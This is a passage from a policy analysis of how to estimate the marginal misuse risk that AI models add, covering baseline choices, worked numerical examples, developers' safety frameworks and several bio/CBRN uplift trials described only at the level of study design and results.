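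Suppose a developer may release the assistant only if its uplift is at most 15 units a year. With the same model and safeguards, the assistant exceeds this limit in the base case, at 23 units, but meets it under the control, at 11.5. Any outside change that cut all the success rates by about 35% or more would bring the base-case uplift within the limit. If the control lapsed halfway through the year and success rates recovered at once, the uplift for the year would be 17.25 units, which is over the limit.

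The calculation is correct, because a law that makes a material hard to get does reduce the harm the assistant adds. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, and notes that this risk isn't an intrinsic property of a model and may change with deployment conditions. But readers can easily take "the uplift is 11.5 units" as a fact about the model. A government that did so might relax the law without realizing that the figure depends on it.

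Researchers must therefore state the level at which they fix each important factor. Saying only that they held legal controls constant isn't enough, because they did so for both the estimate of 23 and the estimate of 11.5, but at different levels.

### Differences and ratios

The ratio is 2.6 with or without the control, so a developer that reported only the ratio would hide the change that reversed the verdict. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. "Absolute" here refers to an increase measured in units of harm instead of as a percentage, not to the total risk in a scenario.

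Converting a percentage into an absolute amount requires a baseline, which can be very uncertain. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about 500 billion US dollars of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. If AI raised that damage by 5% (an invented figure), the increase would be 25 billion dollars at the central estimate, and between 5 and 50 billion across the interval. The same 5% would be only about 0.8 billion if the baseline were the 16.6 billion dollars of losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound and warn that a threshold based on it alone would substantially understate the harm.

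The ratio is still worth reporting because it doesn't change when a factor multiplies both risks. Researchers can estimate it without knowing the number of attempts or the damage, and others can apply it to a new baseline, but only if the factors that differ between the two settings multiply both risks. In the table, the separate group of misusers lowers the ratio from 2.6 to 2.0, even though the assistant adds the same 23 units.

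Equal differences can also arise in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares a world with no significant use of AI with one in which every threat actor in the scenario makes full use of it. Suppose instead that only half the misusers in the worked example use the assistant, whatever the length of their attempt. The risk with the assistant available would be 25.5 units, halfway between 14 and 37. The uplift would be 11.5, the same as under the control, but the ratio would be 1.8 instead of 2.6. If a developer publishes the risk in each scenario, readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio. If it also publishes the levels of the main factors, they can redo the calculation for other conditions.

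### Is any baseline neutral?

If the result depends on the level of each factor, it would help to have a baseline that nobody had to choose. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give reasons to doubt that one exists. They measure the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action. A drug harms a patient, for instance, to the extent that the patient would have done better on a placebo. Cases in which the patient would have done worse on the placebo count separately as benefit. With $u$ for the person's utility (how good the outcome is for them), $x$ for the action and $x_0$ for the default, they prove that

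$$E[u \mid x] - E[u \mid x_0] = E[\text{benefit}] - E[\text{harm}]$$

Misuse uplift is a difference of this kind with the sign reversed, so it subtracts any harm the release prevents from the harm it causes. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, while a strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% survive, compared with 50% untreated. The mild drug harms nobody, but 10% of those who take the strong drug die when they would have lived without it. Likewise, an uplift of zero could mean that a release changed nothing, or that it caused some attacks and prevented others that would have done equal damage.

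The choice of default can determine whether an action counts as harm. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that she keeps them, she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Her action and its outcome are the same in both versions. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single default suits every situation. They regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage of their definition, but they offer no general method for choosing one.

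The world without the model is the most natural candidate for a neutral baseline in misuse estimates, but the result still depends on which tools, laws and defences that world is assumed to contain. The same assistant's estimated uplift could therefore be 11.5, 23 or 30 units. This baseline also doesn't suit every decision. If the safeguarded assistant is already on the market and the developer is considering removing the safeguards, the change would add 53 units to the existing risk (90 minus 37), whereas the uplift of the unprotected assistant over no assistant is 76.

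An analyst could instead hold every factor as it is today. This leaves fewer factors unspecified, but it would include a law that expires next month and the effects of anything the developer released last year. The analyst has to decide whether those belong in the comparison.

Another possible baseline is whatever would have happened anyway. Richens and colleagues give two cases that count against it. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which stops a more skilful thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by another person. Most people would probably say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues hold the second thief's behaviour fixed but let the torturer's behaviour respond to the shot. The two cases have the same causal structure, so that structure can't determine which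 outside factors to hold constant. The choice depends on whether the question is about an action's direct effect or its overall effect. A developer who argues that a rival would have released a similar model anyway also has to specify which effect is in question.

An analyst could also try to avoid choosing a single alternative for comparison by comparing an action with every alternative and keeping the largest harm. Richens and colleagues attribute roughly this approach to Beckers and colleagues, who propose a rival definition of harm. Richens and colleagues object that it makes a mild drug harmful, because some patients who die after taking it would have lived on a stronger one. For misuse, the analyst would have to compare each release with the safest available alternative, and much of the "harm" counted would be a failure to make the world safer.

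Beckers and colleagues object that if standard practice sets the default, a standard treatment that injures a patient counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues reply that the treatment is harmless only in comparison with itself, and that one can compare it with no treatment instead. I think this reply works for their definition, but it means accepting that a default based on standard practice can't reveal harm in that practice.

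### A shared convention or a baseline for each decision

A conventional baseline is one that every developer uses, whatever decision it faces. It makes estimates comparable and stops a developer from choosing a favourable baseline after seeing its results. Developers currently have no such convention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

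Using a baseline from a fixed date also shows how risk accumulates. If each of five releases adds 10 units of risk to the previous total, each stays under a limit of 15 units per release, but the increase over the fixed baseline is 50 units. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let the total risk from AI grow exponentially.

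Some conventions change over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites GAMAB, a principle from European transport regulation named from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This standard tightens as technology gets safer, but if each generation is more dangerous than the last, it would loosen if regulators ever allowed an exception.

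A fixed baseline date, such as 2021, can stop being relevant to the decision. Someone deciding whether to release a model next month needs to compare that month with and without the model. The difference from 2021 could exceed the limit even if withholding the model would change nothing. Testers would also have to reconstruct the conditions of 2021, which they can no longer observe.

GovAI notes that the appropriate baseline may differ with the context or objective. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a 2021 baseline for capabilities, but the company's advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' deployed models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as weighing static historical standards against marginal risk, particularly when they set thresholds for acceptable deployment.

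Fitting the baseline to the decision is risky because the developer usually chooses both. Outsiders may not be able to tell which baseline it chose. Anterola and colleagues compared cyber thresholds and found that Google DeepMind's specifies a world without generative AI as the counterfactual baseline, while OpenAI's two levels specify none.

For a release decision, it seems better to compare the limit with an estimate whose baseline fits the decision, because that estimate reflects what the release would change. A conventional estimate could serve as a check. In the worked example, the developer could report 11.5 units under the current control and 23 units with the factor held at a conventional level, without the control. The 15-unit limit lies between these figures, so the case for release depends on the control, and the developer would need to reassess the release if the control were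 about to lapse.

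## Which other AI systems belong in the baseline

A misuser who can't use the assistant may be able to use another, so an estimate of uplift depends on which AI systems the baseline contains. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. Depending on the answer, the safeguarded assistant in the worked example adds either 23 units of risk a year or none.

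### Candidate baselines

Analysts have five main options:

- No modern AI, as in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.
- The technology of a fixed year: OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021 in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons.
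- The developer's previous model: GovAI cites the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- A competitor's model.
- All the models now available, including open-weight ones.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types: a no-AI baseline ("pre-AI"), which excludes modern AI systems, and a current-AI baseline ("post-AI"), which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which type they use. A reader of a developer's report that claims "no significant uplift" may therefore not be able to tell whether the model is harmless or just no worse than others on the market. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk.

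Even a "no-AI" baseline can contain some AI. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example of a no-AI baseline, but people were already using chatbots in 2023. An uplift estimate excludes the help that the best 2023 models gave if the baseline includes those models, but counts most of it if the baseline is limited to 2021 tools. A trial's baseline can also become closer to one with current AI if participants who are supposed to work without AI use it anyway.

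A developer's previous model is a suitable baseline when the new model will replace it, because the comparison shows what the replacement changes. It is less suitable for judging how much uplift the company has added overall. If a company's first model added 23 units of uplift and its second adds another 10, comparing the two models shows only 10 of the 33 units the company has added. It is also strange to treat the older model as fixed when the company could withdraw it.

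### An open-weight model in the worked example

Suppose anyone can download an open-weight model that is less capable than the assistant but has no working safeguards. The attempts, the damage and the success rates for the assistant are the same as before.

| Length of attempt (invented figures) | Share of attempts | No AI | Assistant with safeguards | Open-weight model | Assistant without safeguards |
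|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 6 months | 15% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Expected harm per year | | 14 units | 37 units | 50 units | 90 units |

The average chance of success with the open-weight model is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 2.4%, or 0.5%. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 units of damage per success, the expected damage is 50 units a year.

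The safeguarded assistant's uplift against a current-AI baseline is zero. Misusers can still download the open-weight model, which gives them a better chance of success than the assistant does for every length of attempt, so the risk stays at 50 units whether or not the developer releases the assistant. Subtracting 50 from 37 would wrongly suggest that the release prevents 13 units of harm.

Different decisions call for different figures:

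| Figure | Calculation | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50 − 50 | Whether to release the safeguarded assistant while the open-weight model is available |
| 40 units | 90 − 50 | Whether to keep the assistant's safeguards |
| 36 units | 50 − 14 | How much governments and defenders should do about the combined effect of the available AI systems |
| 23 units | 37 − 14 | Whether the safeguarded assistant exceeds a limit defined against a world without AI |

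The safeguards now avert 40 units of harm instead of 53. They can no longer prevent the other 13 because the misusers they block use the open-weight model instead. Forty units is still more than the available AI systems contribute in total, so the safeguards matter a lot even if the developer's uplift is zero.

With a current-AI baseline, a model also appears to add less risk if it is released later. If the safeguarded assistant came first, it added 23 units and the open-weight model added 13 more. If the open-weight model came first, it added all 36 and the assistant added none. In both cases, the same two models end up available and the total risk is the same.

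### Models that a developer can withdraw

The uplift is zero as long as the open-weight model remains available. That is a fairly safe assumption because people keep their copies whatever its developer later decides. The assumption would be weaker if the alternative were a rival's hosted assistant, because the rival could patch it, ban accounts or take it down.

Suppose the alternative is a rival's hosted assistant with the same success rates as the open-weight model, and after four months the rival fixes its safeguards so that the assistant no longer helps misusers. For the remaining eight months, the developer's safeguarded assistant adds risk at a rate of 23 units a year, so its uplift for the year is about 15 units. If the developer had weakened its own safeguards to match the rival's original safeguards, its assistant would now be the least protected on the market, and other companies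 could cite it as their baseline.

Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". An open-weight model fits that description well, but a hosted model fits it only if nobody is likely to fix or restrict it soon.

The baseline should also include versions of an open-weight model that other people have modified. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can weaken a model's safety protections after release. It concludes that a comparison at release isn't enough to determine how much harm an open-weight model could cause, and calls for explicit triggers for evaluating the changes.

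The same framework recommends comparing a new open-weight model with existing tools and closed models. If the model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, its added risk is minimal. A comparison of capabilities alone would miss the risk added by easier access. Suppose the safeguarded assistant is the only one on the market, with a risk of 37 units, and another company publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. The risk rises to 90 units because misusers no longer have to get past any safeguards.

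According to GovAI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare their models with open models when deciding on security, such as protection against theft of a model's parameters. It is less clear whether they may do so for safeguards against misuse. The case for allowing the comparison is stronger for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if anyone can download a comparable one. A safeguard on a popular assistant may still hold back people who don't know how to run an open-weight model.

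### How small increases add up

The main objection to a current-AI baseline is that total risk can become unacceptable even though no single release looks dangerous. Alaga and Chen warn of this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that nobody may detect the increase, because each comparison starts from a baseline that has already risen.

How fast the risk increases depends on whether the limit for each new model is a fixed amount or a percentage of the existing risk. Suppose the risk starts at 14 units and ten models are released in turn. If each may add 5 units, the total can reach 64. If each may add 20% of the existing risk, the total can reach about 87, because the allowance grows with the baseline. This helps explain why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* refers to exponential growth, although it also mentions rising investment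 and a growing number of releases. The paper rejects judging open-weight releases against the same developer's previous ones, calling this a slippery slope. Each such release raises the baseline for the next, and the developer can't reverse it.

Measurement error could make the problem worse. If a test is too crude to distinguish an increase of 5 units from none, ten developers could each report no uplift while the risk rose by 50 units.

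GovAI describes this gradual process as a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrasts it with a sudden race to the bottom. In a race, one company abandons its safeguards, and the others then lower theirs to stay competitive. The least responsible company would in effect set the standard for everyone. If a company in the example published an unprotected model as capable as the assistant, the risk would immediately rise to 90 units. The assistant's safeguards would then avert no risk, and its developer could remove them without increasing the calculated risk.

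Other industries also use marginal risk, but seldom in this way. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The European transport rule GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, and a competitor's poorly protected model is closer to the opposite of the state of the art. In the example, a comparable rule would require a new assistant to do no worse than the safeguarded one, at 37 units, even though the open-weight model is at 50.

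GovAI finds a closer parallel in research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low. But strict regulation of those laboratories limits how far the total risk can rise.

### Replies to the accumulation argument

Defenders of a current-AI baseline can appeal to proportionality, the principle that a developer's precautions should match the harm they prevent. Even if the developer in the example made its safeguards impossible to bypass, the risk would remain at 50 units. The money for those safeguards might prevent more harm if it went to hospitals or other likely victims. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise favors using marginal risk rather than total risk where AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks. Proportionality is a good reason to use a current-AI baseline for a release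 decision, but it doesn't answer the concern about accumulation, because AI has still added 36 units of risk that somebody has to deal with.

A related reply is that one developer's restraint achieves little. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

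The benefit of keeping an assistant's safeguards depends partly on how soon a rival releases an equally capable model without them. Suppose such a model will appear in three months whatever the developer does. Keeping the safeguards then averts 40 units a year for three months, or 10 units, and nothing afterwards. The real gap may be about that long. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months.

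This calculation treats the rival's release as certain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Predicting a release could then help cause it. A developer can also hold back without waiting for its rivals. Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, although no incident had prompted it.

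*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so as a first approximation each one's share of the risk should be a tenth to a third of the total, which is hardly negligible. The post is about companies building superintelligent AI, and its arithmetic works best for risks that add up across developers. In misuse, one model can substitute for another, so a developer's marginal contribution may be zero, as in the example, but only if misusers would switch.

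The most promising reply is to keep the marginal test and add a fixed limit on total risk, which would stop the accumulation that the marginal test allows. If the limit is 60 units and the risk is now 50, two more models could each add 5 units, but a third that added the same amount would exceed the limit. Alaga and Chen recommend a less strict approach, in which developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

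A limit on total risk raises a fairness problem, because the developers who release first use up the allowance. It is also hard for one company to enforce. If someone published an open-weight model that raised the risk to 70 units, refusing further releases wouldn't bring it back to 60. Reducing it would take better defences or legal controls, and probably a public body that monitors the total. GovAI considers a gradual rise in the total especially plausible without such a body.

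### When a rival's weaker safeguards could justify relaxing one's own

Some developers reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with less protection. GovAI's October 2025 brief divides the assessment this requires into three steps and finds serious difficulties with each.

The developer must establish that the rival's model is capable enough to be dangerous, which developers find hard even for their own models. For example, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A rival's published results may also be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies have sometimes evaluated models together, which could help.

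The company must then show that its rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Companies may keep safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behavior. Two companies may also achieve equal protection by different methods. GovAI adds that developers appear to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

Mistakes in these two steps are dangerous mainly when a developer overestimates a rival's capability or underestimates the rival's safeguards, because it may then relax its own safeguards without good reason. The opposite mistakes would lead it to keep safeguards it could have relaxed, which is expensive but safer. GovAI points out that competitive pressure could push companies towards the more dangerous mistakes.

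Both steps should be easier for an open-weight model, because a developer can download it, test it and try removing its protections. The developer would still have to show that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk, which requires defining a "meaningful" increase and working out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much. For misuse, GovAI lists three conditions that must hold for the total risk to stay the same, even when both models are equally capable.

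A rival's dangerous model belongs in the baseline only if misusers know about it. GovAI calls this questionable, since they may simply use the best-known assistant. If 40% of misusers in the example have never heard of the open-weight model, the risk with the safeguarded assistant available is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 37 = 44.8 units. If the developer weakened its safeguards until the assistant was as helpful to misusers as the open-weight model, the risk would rise to 50 units, because those who didn't know about the open-weight model would now have its equivalent.

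Another AI system belongs in the baseline only if misusers can easily switch to it. GovAI thinks they usually can, but may not be able to when the alternative is an open-weight model, which can require computing equipment and some skill to set up. A misuser who can't run the model counts the same in the estimate as one who has never heard of it.

The **no complementarities** condition requires that using both models gives misusers no extra benefit. GovAI considers this unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. In the example, the condition fails even if each misuser uses only one model. If the developer relaxed its safeguards so that evasion multiplied the time needed by 1.6 instead of 2, the assistant alone would produce about 48 units of risk, less than the open-weight model's 50. But the open-weight model is better for one-month attempts, and the assistant is slightly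 better for longer ones. If each misuser picked the better model for the time they had, the risk would be about 53 units. Misusers who combined the two within one attempt might do better still.

### What the developers' policies allow

When GovAI wrote its brief, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The table gives the 2025 wording that GovAI quotes for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but these companies may have changed it since.

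| Developer and date of text | What it compares the model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Other developers' AI systems and their safeguards | Whether to proceed when industry-wide risk is high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | The security level it recommends |
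| Meta, February 2025 | The world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a capability threshold |

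At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the comparison helps decide whether a model counts as dangerous, so a model that only matches what is already available may never trigger the framework's stricter requirements. OpenAI's clause applies later, after the company has committed to safeguards for a dangerous capability and has to justify relaxing them. Outsiders are more likely to notice a decision to relax safeguards.

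Anthropic has given competitors' actions more weight in each major revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. That policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

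The July 2026 text explains the change by saying that the previous policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That isn't quite accurate, because the 2024 and 2025 versions included a clause about competitors.

The current policy no longer includes the permission to lower safeguards. For help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of what its competitors do. The policy considers marginal risk when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry but wants to proceed partly because others pose that risk anyway. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to encourage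 regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. Critics of a current-AI baseline would want total risk reported alongside marginal risk in this way, but the promise sets no numerical limit.

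Competitors can also make Anthropic's commitments stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection.

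OpenAI sets more specific conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. These conditions are in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but it began revising the framework in August and could change them.

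A developer can stay more protective than its rival and still increase the total risk. In the relaxed-safeguards example, the assistant alone produced less risk than the open-weight model (48 units against 50), but the total rose to 53. OpenAI's clause therefore depends mostly on the company's judgement of the overall risk, which GovAI considers very difficult to verify. The clause covers both High and Critical models, so it could apply to the most dangerous capabilities OpenAI tracks.

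In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line that had made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It kept a narrower provision allowing it to adjust security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It also says that some protections reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide them. That is fair for protection against theft when equivalent models are easy to steal elsewhere, but less convincing for misuse safeguards if many misusers don't switch to another model.

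Microsoft's baseline is one of the clearer ones because it explicitly includes open-weight models. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool but doesn't say whether other AI models count. In the worked example, the safeguarded assistant's uplift would be zero if they do and 23 units if they don't.

Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. GovAI finds it unclear how Meta applies this test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from July 2025, which is later than the text GovAI quotes.

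Taken literally, the test can excuse every developer at once. Suppose two companies release equally capable assistants without safeguards, and no other AI is available. The risk is 14 units with neither assistant and 90 with one or both. Each company can say that its model makes no difference, although together the two models add 76 units. GovAI compares this to a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable.

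## Public information and the control group

Researchers can estimate how often people succeed without AI by running a randomised trial. They randomly assign participants to work with the AI model or to join a control group that works without it. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of what the model adds. This estimate depends heavily on what the control group may use, which normally includes a search engine and most of what people have published online.

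### What randomisation secures

A trial holds external factors constant in two ways. The organisers give both groups the same hours, materials and web access. They can't make people equally skilled or patient, so they assign them to groups at random, and any imbalance in these traits tends to shrink as the groups grow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats random assignment as the standard because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

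Randomisation doesn't make the conditions a trial supplies realistic. Suppose a harm requires both obtaining materials and completing laboratory work. A trial supplies the materials and finds that the model raises success at the laboratory work from 5% to 10% (all figures here are invented). If only 20% of misusers could obtain the materials, the chance of completing both steps would rise from 1% to 2%. The trial's 5-point difference would overstate the real difference of one point, although its ratio of 2 would be correct.

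The ratio is also wrong if the model helps with the step that the trial left out. If the model raised the chance of obtaining materials from 20% to 40%, the chance of completing both steps would rise from 1% to 4%, a difference of 3 percentage points and a ratio of 4.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial so far of whether language models help novices in a physical biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

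The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the control group's true rate is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to success rates of about 2% to 17% with the models.

An interval this wide would leave many release decisions unresolved. In the worked example, the risk without the assistant was 14 units a year and the developer could accept an uplift of 15. The assistant passes if it raises the risk to no more than 29 units, about 2.1 times the risk without it. If a trial of that assistant gave this same interval, the developer still wouldn't know whether the assistant passed.

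The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the control group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that language models increase success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group.

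Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%. This comparison is less reliable because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in. Although 64 people stayed in each group, the kinds of people who stayed may have differed between the groups.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. With public information alone, the control group did much better than experts expected at cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. It did much worse than expected at the core sequence, where specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% success without models. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues relies on expert judgement for success rates without AI, so errors of this size would carry over directly into its estimate of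 uplift.

Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, so their trial compares $p_{pre}$ with $p_{none}$. A developer would still need to work out how much its safeguards reduce the difference. They also gave the group new models as these came out, including GPT-5 in August, so the result describes access to a changing set of models. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

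### Planning with and without a model

Researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested plans instead of laboratory work in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks in fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model being tested, an unnamed system that had not yet been released.

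The participants formed three groups. The control-only group planned for one day with a search engine, and the treatment-only group did the same with the model. The crossover group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.

This design gives two estimates. "Generative" uplift compares the treatment-only group with everyone who planned without the model on the first day. "Revisionist" uplift compares the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, which should make the second estimate more precise.

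The second comparison doesn't hold time constant, however. The first day lasted six hours and the second added four more, but no group revised its plans without the model. Suppose plans averaged 4 out of 10 on the first day and 5.5 after revision, but would have reached 5 after four more hours with a search engine (invented figures). The model would then account for only 0.5 of the 1.5-point gain. Inviting the control-only group back for a second day without the model would have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time.

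Gupta and colleagues find "material uplift" only if both comparisons show a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale on the same measure. Extra time alone therefore can't produce a positive finding, but it could turn a gain that appears only in new plans into a confirmed one.

It is also unclear how well the groups match. The paper calls the study a randomised trial in a table comparing it with earlier work, but its account of recruitment says only that the organisers tried to balance the groups by previous experience with language models. If they didn't assign people at random, the groups may differ in other ways.

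The study found material uplift only in the radiological scenarios. Amazon then added training data and updated its content filters, and a follow-up test found no uplift above the threshold. In the chemical scenarios, the model gave expert-level instruction in 69% of the cases that experts rated, but the plans didn't meet the test for material uplift. People with a search engine may have found much of the same information, or people with the model may have been unable to turn good instruction into better plans within hours. Scoring the model's answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

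External factors such as policing affected the results through the experts' scores. Some experts estimated how likely the authorities were to stop a plan at each stage. They may have been wrong, but because they didn't know who had used the model, they should have applied the same beliefs to both groups.

The study also compared the experts' estimates with records of real plots. The experts gave chemical plans written with the model an average 11% chance of causing mass casualties, while about 3% of past chemical plots had caused them. The difference passed one of the study's auxiliary thresholds, but it isn't evidence of uplift, because it compares opinions about plans with the outcomes of real attempts, and the control group's plans might have scored just as high.

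The two studies fixed external factors at very different levels:

| External factor | Hong and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | The web of summer 2025, with known AI tools blocked for controls | A traditional search engine for those without the model |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours for both groups | Six hours, plus four more for the crossover group |
| Tools and materials | A fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials | None used; plans had to fit a fixed budget |
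| Help from other people | No messaging or email; forums were read-only | Staff checked progress and solved technical problems |
| Defences and policing | Removed | Estimated by experts |
| Obtaining materials | Removed | Planned but not attempted |

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study also didn't have to set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. Neither study exposed participants to the legal barriers a real misuser would face.

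### Smaller and earlier trials

Gupta and colleagues summarise several other trials. In a 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, ten people worked in a biological laboratory, five with AI and five without. The results tended to favour the group with AI, but groups of five are too small to provide strong evidence. For example, if four of five people succeeded with AI and one of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in ten. Anthropic's laboratory trial, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift.

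The other trials used planning or computer-based tasks:

- RAND (2024) assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), using models from the summer of 2023.
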